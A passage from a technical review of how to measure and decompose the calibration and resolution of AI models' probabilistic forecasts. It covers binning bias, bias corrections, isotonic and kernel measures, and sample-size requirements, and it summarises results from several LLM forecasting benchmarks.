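Of these measures, only the ratio tries to hold ability itself fixed. To do this, it relies on assumptions about normal distributions. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the long-held view that the ratio is fully independent of $d'$ and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

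The method doesn't work for most questions that people ask language models, because those questions aren't a choice between two answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that an open question involves no two-way decision from which to calculate $d'$. If one treats "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is near 1 whatever the model does. An early version of the paper contained this mistake.

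Cacioli now uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes,

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. This is the resolution term of the logarithmic score divided by its uncertainty term, so it ignores miscalibration, as AUROC does. It doesn't quite hold accuracy fixed. For model G it is 6.5%, and after reweighting G to 60% it is 7.3%.

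Cacioli first reported that, across 224,000 answers from four small open models, the information measure fell as accuracy rose, ranking the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. But the automatic marker was at fault. It often rejected correct answers that were inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better marking, Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and it dropped from first to third on the information measure. The measure's rank correlation with accuracy weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and to zero on a second question set. A marker that is stricter with one model than with another distorts both the model's accuracy and its apparent self-knowledge, and the error carries over into any method that controls for accuracy.

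## How do confidence distributions, bins and sample size distort the estimates?

The calibration figures in the previous sections often come from only a few hundred questions. On a set of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model gets a reliability term and an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero. If 20 events each have an 80% chance, exactly 16 of them happen only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the observed frequency differs from the stated 80%, and a difference in either direction adds to both measures as if it were miscalibration.

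### The upward bias

Suppose a calibrated model states the probability $p_k$ on $n_k$ questions. The observed frequency $o_k$ varies around $p_k$ with variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$, so that is the average value of the squared gap. The reliability term gives the gap a weight of $n_k/N$, and $n_k$ cancels:

$$E[\mathrm{REL}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

Each occupied bin adds $p_k(1-p_k)/N$ to the estimated reliability term, however many questions it holds. With 200 questions and $p(1-p)$ averaging 0.15, ten bins add 0.0075 in total and two add 0.0015. If the model is miscalibrated, the estimate exceeds its true reliability term by a similar amount.

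ECE has a bias too. With $K$ equally full bins, a calibrated model's average ECE is roughly

$$E[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{K\,p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The table gives the average result on 200 questions spread evenly over the bins, assuming the model is off by the same amount in every bin and the true frequencies give $p(1-p) = 0.15$.

| True gap | Reliability, 2 bins | Reliability, 10 bins | ECE, 2 bins | ECE, 10 bins |
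|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 0.0075 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| 5 points | 0.0040 | 0.0100 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| 20 points | 0.0415 | 0.0475 | 0.200 | 0.201 |

A model that uses two probabilities and is five points off on both looks better calibrated, on either measure, than a perfectly calibrated model that uses ten. With ten bins, a true ECE difference of 0.05 between two models appears as only 0.011. The bias in ECE shrinks as miscalibration grows, because chance then rarely reverses the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulations based on image classifiers, where the standard ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models.

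The number of distinct confidence values a language model uses affects its measured reliability. In the LifeEval data, chat models kept to multiples of 5% more often than reasoning models did. If an analyst groups answers by exact confidence, a model that states 83%, 86% and 88% fills three groups where another fills one with 85%, and its measured reliability is worse only because its answers are split into smaller groups. If every forecast is different, each group holds one case and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score.

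Small test sets make this a practical problem. GPT-5's ECE on the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench was 0.078. If its confidences had been spread evenly across ten bins, with 20 questions in each, that ECE would be hard to distinguish from a perfectly calibrated model's.

### Where the bin edges fall

Grouping nearby probabilities into fewer bins reduces this noise, but it can hide real errors. Suppose a model states 82% confidence on half of its answers and gets 85% of them right. On the other half, it states 98% and gets 95% right. With ten equal-width bins, its ECE is 0.03. With five, both groups fall in the bin from 80% to 100%, the errors cancel, and ECE is zero. Roelofs and colleagues cite a proof that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. With limited data, the binned estimate can be too high or too low.

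Round numbers cause a further problem because they often lie exactly on a bin edge. Suppose a model states 85%, 90% and 95% on 100 answers each and gets 79, 94 and 98 right. ECE is 0.017 if the code puts the 90% answers in the bin below the edge and 0.043 if it puts them in the bin above.

Machine learning researchers usually use 15 bins of equal width. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases, so their edges depend on the model's confidences. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins less biased than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tested. But language models repeat a few confidence values so often that equal-mass bins may have to split answers with identical confidence, and the result then depends on how the software orders ties. It is simpler to group these models' answers by stated confidence and then correct for the noise.

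If a model uses many different confidence values, the best number of bins grows with the number of questions. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that, for equal-mass bins, the error in the estimated curve shrinks fastest when the number of bins grows like the cube root of the sample size, so the number of bins should only double when there are eight times as many questions. Futami and Fujisawa derive the number of bins that minimizes an upper bound on the bias in ECE in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024).

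Roelofs and colleagues' own method, the monotonic sweep, uses the data to set the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until a bin with higher confidence has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, then goes back one step. They tested whether this helps an analyst choose between three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. The sweep led to the same choice as a more elaborate estimate of the true error in seven of the ten cases, compared with three for the standard ECE.

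### What the three components lose inside a bin

Murphy's decomposition is exact only if all forecasts in a group are the same. Once a bin mixes different forecasts, two more terms appear, as Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathrm{REL}-\mathrm{RES}+\mathrm{UNC}+\mathrm{WBV}-\mathrm{WBC}.$$

WBV is the variance of the forecasts within bins, and WBC is twice their covariance with the outcomes. If a bin contains equal numbers of 81% and 89% forecasts, and the events happen at exactly those rates, WBV is 0.0016 and WBC is 0.0032. The usual three components then add up to 0.0016 more than the real Brier score, because they don't count the model's ability to tell the two kinds of event apart within the bin.

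The loss can be large. Stephenson and colleagues scored 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three components added up to as much as 25% more. They suggest adding the lost terms to resolution:

$$\mathrm{GRES} = \mathrm{RES}-\mathrm{WBV}+\mathrm{WBC}.$$

This generalized resolution (GRES) changed much less with the number of bins, but it no longer measures resolution alone, because it subtracts the miscalibration that binning misses. For the model above that states 82% and 98%, a single bin misses 0.0025 of resolution and 0.0009 of miscalibration, so GRES adds back only the difference, 0.0016.

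### Subtracting the noise

Noise distorts all three components of the Brier score, even though the score itself is unbiased. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) reports that the standard method overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty, while its estimate of resolution can err in either direction. With 200 questions, ten bins and a base rate of 50%, the average errors are +0.0075 for reliability, +0.00625 for resolution and −0.00125 for uncertainty. These errors cancel in the total score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* concludes that the same problem makes the standard decomposition too optimistic about the score a model could reach after recalibration.

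Ferro and Fricker's correction estimates the noise in each bin from the outcomes themselves and subtracts it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{REL}' &= \mathrm{REL}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,o_k(1-o_k)\\
\mathrm{UNC}' &= \mathrm{UNC}+\frac{b(1-b)}{N-1}\\
\mathrm{RES}' &= \mathrm{RES}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n_k-1}\,o_k(1-o_k)+\frac{b(1-b)}{N-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

For the earlier model that states 80% on 50 questions and 20% on another 50, reliability falls from 0.0100 to 0.0069, resolution falls from 0.0900 to 0.0894, and uncertainty rises from 0.2400 to 0.2424. The Brier score is still 0.16.

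The correction matters most in small bins. If 14 of 20 events forecast at 80% happen, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the estimated noise is 0.0111, so the correction removes the entire apparent ten-point error. If 140 of 200 happen, 0.0089 remains. A corrected term can be negative, which only means that the gaps were smaller than chance would usually make them. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be unbiased. One obstacle is a bin with a single forecast, because its noise can't be estimated from one outcome. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) makes a similar correction to the squared version of ECE and excludes single-forecast bins.

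The corrected figure still needs a margin of error. A small change in $o_k$ changes the squared gap by twice the gap times that change. Carrying this through the formula gives an approximate standard error for the reliability term:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{REL}) \approx \frac{2}{N}\sqrt{\sum_k n_k\,(p_k-o_k)^2\,o_k(1-o_k)}.$$

For the same model it is 0.0077, larger than the corrected reliability term. The corrected estimate varies a little more than this because the noise estimate also varies.

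The approximation fails for well-calibrated models. If every gap were zero, it would give a standard error of zero, although the next sample would certainly produce gaps. For a calibrated model, it is better to calculate how large the reliability term gets by chance. With ten bins and 200 questions, as in the table above, 5% of perfectly calibrated models would have a measured reliability above about 0.014.

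### Isotonic regression instead of bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins. Using 86 forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, they found that 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins gave drastically different reliability diagrams. Their method, CORP, assumes only that events with higher forecasts do not happen less often. It uses isotonic regression to find the non-decreasing set of frequencies that best fits the outcomes.

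The algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher frequency than the next one up, it merges the two and averages their outcomes, until no such pair is left. Suppose a model states 10%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The 1 at 30% is followed by two zeros, so these three outcomes merge into a group with a frequency of one third. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1.

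The components are then differences between Brier scores, as in Siegert's derivation. Miscalibration (MCB) is the original score minus the recalibrated one, 0.187 − 0.111 = 0.076. Discrimination (DSC) is the score from always forecasting the base rate minus the recalibrated one, 0.250 − 0.111 = 0.139. Neither can be negative, and the Brier score always equals MCB − DSC + uncertainty. If the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, the components match Murphy's.

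For Niamey, the decomposition gives:

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Weather model, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The European Centre's forecasts ranked last, scoring worse than the base rate, which scored 0.244. But they separated wet days from dry ones better than two of the other sets of forecasts, and recalibration would move them up to second place.

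CORP and Murphy's method give different results when a forecaster assigns higher probabilities to less likely events. In Yates's example, stocks always rose when an analyst gave a 20% chance of a rise and never rose when the analyst gave 70%. Murphy's method gives these forecasts the highest possible resolution, while CORP merges them into one group and so gives them zero discrimination. CORP's treatment suits AI models, since users rarely want to read a high probability as a low one.

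The last column of the Niamey table is probably too favourable, though. Isotonic regression is fitted to the same outcomes that are used for scoring, and in the example with six forecasts it turned 90% into certainty because of one event. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, warn that this overfitting biases the components. CORP removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but a calibrated model that uses many different forecast values still gets a positive MCB.

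Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration curve on separate data. They then average the squared distance between each stated probability and its recalibrated value. That distance is still too large on average, because errors in the fitted curve add to it. An analyst could also measure how much the fitted curve improves the Brier score on the new data, but this figure is too low, because a noisy curve improves the score less than the true one would. If the fitted curve is right on average, the two errors are equal and opposite, so calculating both figures gives a range around the true value.

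Dimitriadis and Puke replace the isotonic curve with a straight line, $\alpha+\beta p$, fitted to the outcomes. The line has two parameters for every model, however many different probabilities the model uses. In the example with 200 questions, the bias for a calibrated model would be about 0.0015 whether it used two values or ten. However, a line can miss some kinds of miscalibration. If a model's probabilities are too low at both ends of the scale and too high in the middle, the errors may largely cancel.

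A simulation can also show what each model would score if it were calibrated. For each question, the analyst draws an outcome that is "yes" with the probability the model stated, then calculates ECE or MCB from these outcomes, and repeats this a thousand times. Dimitriadis and colleagues use such draws to put a band around the diagonal of a reliability diagram, showing how far a calibrated model's curve would usually stray. Because the draws use the model's own probabilities, the simulated scores reflect how many different values the model uses and how often it uses each. Suppose one model's ECE is 0.08 when chance alone would give 0.07, and another's is 0.06 when chance alone would give 0.02. The evidence of miscalibration is much stronger for the second model, even though its ECE is lower.

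### Comparing models that use different probabilities

Even with unlimited data, ECE depends on how often a model outputs each probability. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic give the example of a model that outputs either 30% or 60%, while the event happens half the time in both cases. Its error is 20 points at 30% and 10 points at 60%. Its ECE is 0.19 if it outputs 30% on nine questions in ten, and 0.11 if it does so on one in ten.

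Their conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE) drops the weights. In this example it adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" at each stated probability, 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.10, whatever the mix. For models that use many probabilities, it has to share information between nearby values. With yes/no events, their estimator amounts to fitting a smooth curve to the errors $r_i = y_i - p_i$ as a function of the stated probability, and then measuring the size of that curve:

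$$\mathrm{CKCE} = 2\,r^{\top}(K+\lambda N I)^{-1}K\,(K+\lambda N I)^{-1}r.$$

Here $r$ lists the errors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and each entry of the matrix $K$ measures how similar two stated probabilities are with a function called a kernel. The number $\lambda$ sets the amount of smoothing, and the paper uses $\lambda=N^{-1/4}$.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested CKCE on three image classifiers and a model that gave every label the same probability. On all 10,000 test images, CKCE, ECE and an older kernel measure ranked the four models in the same order. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples of 500 images. CKCE recovered the full order in 700 of the samples, and the older kernel measure did so in just over half. In another test, they changed the brightness of photographs. CKCE always ranked the same one of two classifiers as better calibrated, but the older measure's ranking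 changed with the brightness.

The estimator depends more on the confidence distribution than the definition does, because smoothing pulls the curve towards zero wherever a model has few forecasts. In the example with 30% and 60%, the true value is 0.10 whether 30% is the common forecast or the rare one. With 1,000 questions, the paper's value of $\lambda$ and a kernel that treats the two probabilities as unrelated, the estimate averages about 0.06 when 30% is common and 0.025 when it is rare. The smoother kernel in the experiments shares information between values and should be less affected. CKCE also has its own bias, and Moskvichev and Sejdinovic say that CKCE would be hard to turn into a significance test.

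Other kernel measures have different trade-offs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists one that is unbiased and fast but can be negative, and several that are slow on large data sets because they compare every pair of cases.

Whether to drop the weights depends on the purpose. ECE suits someone who will use a model on questions like those in the test, because it gives the most weight to the probabilities the model states most often. CKCE is better for judging whether two models' probabilities are equally trustworthy when one model states a given probability, such as 60%, more often than the other.

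### How many questions separate skill from luck

Chance affects the overall Brier score as well, although it doesn't bias it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster with a "savant" who knows every true probability. If each event has a 50% chance, the savant states 50% and scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster who always states 60% scores either 0.16 or 0.36, which averages 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error worsens the average score by only 0.01, a tenth of the standard deviation. This forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating the savant after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400.

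Nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice one has to compare two forecasters on the same questions. If they state $q$ and $q'$, the difference between their squared errors is

$$(q'-y)^2-(q-y)^2=(q'-q)(q'+q-2y).$$

Only $y$ is left to chance, so the variance is $4p(1-p)(q'-q)^2$, which is never more than $(q'-q)^2$. Let $\delta$ be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two sets of forecasts. The standard error of the gap in Brier scores over $N$ independent questions is then at most $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. For an observed gap $\Delta$ to be at least two standard errors wide, $N$ has to be about $(2\delta/\Delta)^2$:

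| Typical difference between forecasts | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.005 | Gap of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 20 points | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |

These numbers are for judging whether an observed gap is convincing. Someone planning a test needs about twice as many questions, because a true gap of two standard errors will fall short of the threshold half the time. Doubling the number of questions raises the chance of detecting the gap to about 80%. Small calibration errors are especially hard to detect this way. Being off by 5 points on events near 50% adds an average of 0.0025 per question to the Brier score. A gap of that size reaches two standard errors at 1,600 questions, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,100.

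MacKay applied the rule to a tournament at the University of York, where members of the mathematics department forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. MacKay won by 0.002 and concludes that this was probably luck, since a convincing lead would have been about 0.02. The prize for first place also gave players a reason to misstate their probabilities, even under a proper score. With a few games left, MacKay protected the lead by stating more cautious probabilities than those calculated, while a player further behind would have had reason to gamble on extreme ones. Collecting all forecasts in advance prevents this.

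### Intervals for differences in the components

MacKay's formula treats the questions as fixed, so it accounts only for chance in the outcomes. The paired bootstrap also accounts for chance in which questions were sampled. For reliability and resolution, the analyst redraws the questions repeatedly, decomposes both models' scores on each redraw, and usually takes the middle 95% of the differences between the models as the confidence interval.

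For reliability, the bootstrap interval is centred in the wrong place because each redraw adds more noise to frequencies that were already noisy. A calibrated model with ten bins and 200 questions has a measured reliability of 0.0075 on average, and its redraws average about 0.015. If the other model is also calibrated but uses only two values, the true difference is zero, but the measured difference averages 0.006 and the redrawn differences centre on roughly 0.012. A simple fix is to keep the width of the bootstrap interval but centre it on the bias-corrected difference.

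The width is also unreliable when a model is almost perfectly calibrated, for the same reason that the standard error formula failed. Dimitriadis and Puke's tests of whether two forecasters are equally well calibrated, or discriminate equally well, address this by adjusting the p-value for the possibility that a component's true value is zero. This adjustment makes the tests somewhat conservative. Earlier methods, including one by Siegert, estimated the uncertainty for one forecaster at a time.

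Testing the components separately can reveal differences that don't show up in the overall score. Dimitriadis and Puke compared forecasts of American inflation by professional economists and by consumers. The two groups' average scores usually didn't differ significantly and their calibration was similar, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low. The same tests work for yes/no probabilities, because such a probability is the average of an outcome coded 0 or 1.

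### Related questions and many models

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but forecasting questions often aren't, since one election can settle ten of them. If 200 questions come in 20 groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of an average rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The set then carries about as much information as 54 independent questions. If related questions land in the same bin, the upward bias in reliability can also rise by a factor of 3.7, from 0.0075 to 0.028 with ten bins.

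The 4,928 Pacific forecasts, for example, cover 56 neighbouring stretches of ocean on only 88 dates. The remedy is to resample whole groups in the bootstrap, such as all questions about one election or all forecasts for one date. This works only if there are enough groups. The conclave example has 100 questions but only one election, so no method could produce a useful interval.

Leaderboards also have a multiple comparisons problem. ConfidenceBench includes 15 models, which make 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about five "significant" differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 105, which raises the gap required for significance from about 2 standard errors to 3.5. Detecting a given gap then takes about three times as many questions.

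Picking the model with the best score exaggerates its lead in a similar way. If luck shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the top scorer among 20 equally good models will score about 0.019 better than their average but have no advantage on the next set of questions. Retesting the leader on new questions, against one or two rivals chosen beforehand, removes most of this exaggeration.

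## What have decompositions of AI forecasts found?

AI models with similar Brier scores can differ in reliability and resolution, and which component distinguishes them depends on the questions. The better models' advantage came mainly from resolution in one simulated world and mainly from reliability in another. Several published comparisons are too small to show an advantage in either component.

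### Claude Opus on prediction markets

Li and colleagues asked six models 3,000 Polymarket questions and give a full Murphy decomposition for Claude Opus. It compares about 1,500 questions settled by the end of 2024, whose outcomes may have been in the model's training data, with about 1,500 settled after June 2025, nearly all of them too late to have been included.

| | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled after June 2025 | Change |
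|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 | −0.011 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 | −0.014 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 | −0.014 |
| Skill relative to the base rate | 11% | 10% | |

Opus scored better on the events it couldn't have known about, but its skill hardly changed. The newer questions had a more lopsided base rate (an uncertainty of 0.215 means 31% or 69%), which alone would have lowered the score by 0.018 (lower is better). Resolution fell from 21% of uncertainty to 16%, as one would expect if the model remembered some of the older outcomes, while its probabilities became better calibrated. Each change is only about two standard errors, so the pattern is plausible but not firmly established. Li and colleagues label the model just "Opus", and the scores don't exactly match either of the two versions they tested, though Opus 4.6 comes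 closer.

They did not publish a decomposition for the other models, but they compared models in pairs on the newer questions. Qwen2.5-32B beat the 7B version by 0.024 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.035). Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 by 0.009 (0.001 to 0.017), the only difference among the Claude models whose interval excluded zero. This is weak evidence because there were five comparisons.

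In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four newer models to recall how past Polymarket questions had turned out, and published a Murphy decomposition of the results. In this decomposition, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty should equal the Brier score, apart from rounding. For Claude Opus 4.7 the printed components give 0.0102 − 0.0031 + 0.2110 = 0.2181, but the printed Brier score is 0.1017. If the other figures are right, resolution must be about 0.12, not 0.003. The mistake would mislead anyone comparing the models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest printed resolution of the four but the lowest when resolution is calculated from the other columns.

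### How much of the variation comes from the model

On the newer questions in the study by Li and colleagues, the squared errors of two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75. An event that surprised one usually surprised the others. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, put a number on this. They gave 40 resolved questions from the forecasting site Manifold to seven models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each with a short briefing. They then described the squared error of model $m$ on question $i$ as

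$$s_{im} = \mu + u_m + v_i + \varepsilon_{im}$$

and estimated how much each term varies. The question term $v_i$ accounted for 85.2% of the variance and the model term $u_m$ for 0.5%.

The choice of model can matter even when it explains only a small percentage of the variance in squared error. Much of the question's share comes from chance in how events turn out. Suppose seven models all give 80% to every question, and each event does have an 80% chance of happening. Their squared errors are 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, so all of the variance lies between questions, although the questions are equally hard. Even a small share for the model can reflect a useful difference. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, then 0.5% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.018 between models, about as large as the superforecasters' lead over the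 market on ForecastBench.

The shares show how many questions a comparison needs. When all models answer the same 40 questions, the question term cancels, and the remaining 14.3% of the variance adds noise of 14.3/40, or 0.36%, to each model's average. That is nearly as large as the 0.5% that comes from real differences between the models, so 40 questions can't rank them reliably.

The shares also vary between sets of questions. In a variant of the test with differently written briefings, the question accounted for 87% on Manifold, 77% on questions from ForecastBench and 61% on questions about event counts in ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The model's share was 0.8%, 3.2% and 7.5%, respectively. Jenkins and Cardei caution that seven models are barely enough to estimate the model's share.

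Models differ much more in the direction of their errors than in their Brier scores. *OptimismBench* (2026) measured how far 16 models lean towards good or bad outcomes, and found that the model accounted for 35.3% of the variance in this lean and the scenario for 24.2%. Fourteen models were too optimistic, and two Claude models were too pessimistic. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the lean disappeared. Models probably differ more on this measure partly because a squared error depends on how the event turned out, while a lean is visible in the stated probabilities. A consistent lean still adds to the reliability term, but it is among the easier faults to correct.

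### Resolution gained from information

Jenkins and Cardei also tested how much models gain from extra information. Each model saw a question four times: on its own, with neutral background, with a short summary of the facts, and with further facts and analysis. The researchers sorted the forecasts into five bins and measured how much resolution rose between the first version and the last. Ranking the seven models by this gain gave a fairly similar order to ranking them by their final Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.07). A simpler measure, the average rise in the probability given to what happened, had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the final Brier scores.

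However, the AI model that wrote these briefings knew the outcomes. It had instructions not to reveal them, and an audit found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases, but it could still choose facts that favored the actual outcome. Jenkins and Cardei therefore had a model that didn't know the outcomes write a second set. The average probability given to the actual outcome rose from 52% to 69% with the first set, but only to 57% with the second. A version of the resolution measure that adjusts for each model's initial accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 on the first set and 0.05 on the second.

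Some of the apparent gain could also be chance. With 40 questions, five filled bins and a base rate of 50%, forecasts that contain no information have an average resolution of 4 × 0.25/40 = 0.025. A model that forecasts about 50% on every question when it has no information, and spreads its forecasts out when given a briefing, would appear to gain that much resolution even if the briefing were worthless. For comparison, Opus's resolution on the newer Polymarket questions was 0.034.

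### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

All these estimates are limited because each real event happens only once, whereas a simulated world can be run again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) took the first step toward this approach with FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete. Models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen later. The paper covers 4,655 yes/no questions but only 11 games, and scores each forecast against a single continuation of its game. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. With only one continuation per game, it is impossible to tell whether the models got worse or the events became less predictable.

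In the second *ForecastBench-Sim* paper, from November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each world 1,000 times from the same saved state with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs estimates its true probability $q$. Knowing $q$ makes it possible to subtract the unavoidable part of the expected Brier score, $q(1-q)$, which leaves $(f-q)^2$, the excess Brier score of a forecast $f$. This score doesn't depend on whether the event happened to occur. MacKay's forecaster, who says 60% for events with a 50% chance, would get an excess score of about 0.01 on every question. The estimate of $q$ has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, which adds no more than 0.00025 to the average score.

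No bins are needed to split the result. Write $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_q$ for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the true probabilities, and $r$ for the correlation between them, which Lee and colleagues call discrimination. Then the average excess score is

$$\overline{(f-q)^2} = (\bar f-\bar q)^2 + (\sigma_f-r\sigma_q)^2 + (1-r^2)\,\sigma_q^2.$$

The first term is the squared bias. The second is the penalty for forecasts that vary more, or less, than the information in them justifies. Both are forms of miscalibration, and shifting and rescaling the forecasts would remove them. The third term is the variation in the true probabilities not captured by the forecasts, which this correction cannot remove.

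The researchers tested 24 models on FreeCiv and on Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. These are the results for events with a true probability between 5% and 95%:

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 983 | 750 |
| Models that beat a constant 50% | 23 | 0 |
| Models that beat the base rate from other worlds | 17 | 0 |
| Rank correlation of the score with general capability | 0.80 | 0.18 |
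| Rank correlation of discrimination with general capability | 0.77 | 0.72 |

(General capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.)

In Micropolis, models differed mainly in discrimination, which corresponds to resolution. The correlation between discrimination and excess score was −0.88, and the models' biases went in both directions.

In FreeCiv, by contrast, missing information explains almost none of the differences between models. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 5% and 95%, so $\sigma_q^2$ is about 0.068. No model's forecasts had a correlation above 0.27 with the true probabilities, which puts the third term between 0.063 and 0.068 for practically every model. But the average excess score was 0.141 and the best was 0.103. The differences between models come from bias and from forecasts that varied too much for the little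 information they contained. More capable models did discriminate better in FreeCiv too, but the improvement was too small to matter compared with their miscalibration.

### Selecting questions by their true probability

Lee and colleagues also scored rare events separately, those with a true probability of at most 5%. Every model's average forecast for these events was too high. In Micropolis, the average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the average true probability was 1.5%. In FreeCiv, they ranged from 13% to 34%, while the average true probability was 2%.

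These figures don't prove that the models overestimate rare events, because the questions were selected by their true probability, which the forecasters couldn't see. Suppose the reports on two kinds of city look the same, but the chance of a flood is 2% in one kind and 18% in the other. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible forecast is 10% for every city, and it is perfectly calibrated. Yet the same forecast looks eight points too high on the questions with a true probability below 5%, and eight points too low on the rest. The FreeCiv results show this pattern, since every model was too high on the rare events and too low on average on the others. Lee and colleagues warn that a plot of forecasts grouped by true probability does not measure calibration.

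Selecting questions by probability is still better than selecting them by outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating. But on a set of rare events, forecasters can improve their scores by forecasting low on every question. The nine models that beat the base rate on FreeCiv's rare events had the lowest forecasts overall, which worsened their scores on the other questions. Models' average forecasts on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.94. A good score on the rare events was therefore little evidence of skill at judging them. A constant forecast of 50% beat every model on the other FreeCiv questions, but it had a similar advantage because the researchers had chosen those questions to average 50%. On all 1,100 yes/no questions together, nine models beat the constant forecast.

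The replays also start from the complete saved game, while the models see only a report, so an excess score of zero may be impossible. For Starsim, the study's third simulation, which simulates disease outbreaks, the researchers made a forecast from standard epidemic equations using only the numbers in the report. Only 7 of the 24 models beat it when forecasting infections without a vaccine, so most could have done better on that task with the information they had.

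### Agents that research past events

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) presents FABench, which covers the most recent models. The benchmark contains 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, about events that have since been decided. AI agents can research them in an archive of older news and on the live web, with later pages filtered out. Wang and colleagues report the Brier Index and ECE instead of Murphy's components, but for some models one can work out roughly where the differences lie.

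GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same accuracy, with Brier Indices of 58.4 and 57.5 (Brier scores of 0.173 and 0.181). Their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 questions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.058 by chance, so Astra's result is consistent with perfect calibration. About one in twenty perfectly calibrated models would have an ECE above 0.08, so Opus's miscalibration is probably real.

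For the same bins, the reliability term is never smaller than the square of ECE, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The reliability term for Opus is therefore at least 0.012, of which chance would explain about 0.005. The remaining 0.007 is nearly the whole gap of 0.008 between the two Brier scores. On this evidence the two models have about the same resolution, and recalibration could bring Opus level. (The comparison is slightly uneven, since Astra declined some political questions.)

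Research improved the Brier Index of all eight models, by 3.4 points on average, and lowered ECE for seven. The exception was the small open model Qwen3.6-35B. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.233 while its ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139, so the improvement almost certainly came from resolution. Leaked outcomes don't seem to explain the gains, because the archive alone, which contains nothing from after 1 July, produced about four fifths of them. The amount an agent read mattered more, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between pages read per question and the gain in accuracy. Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without research, read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

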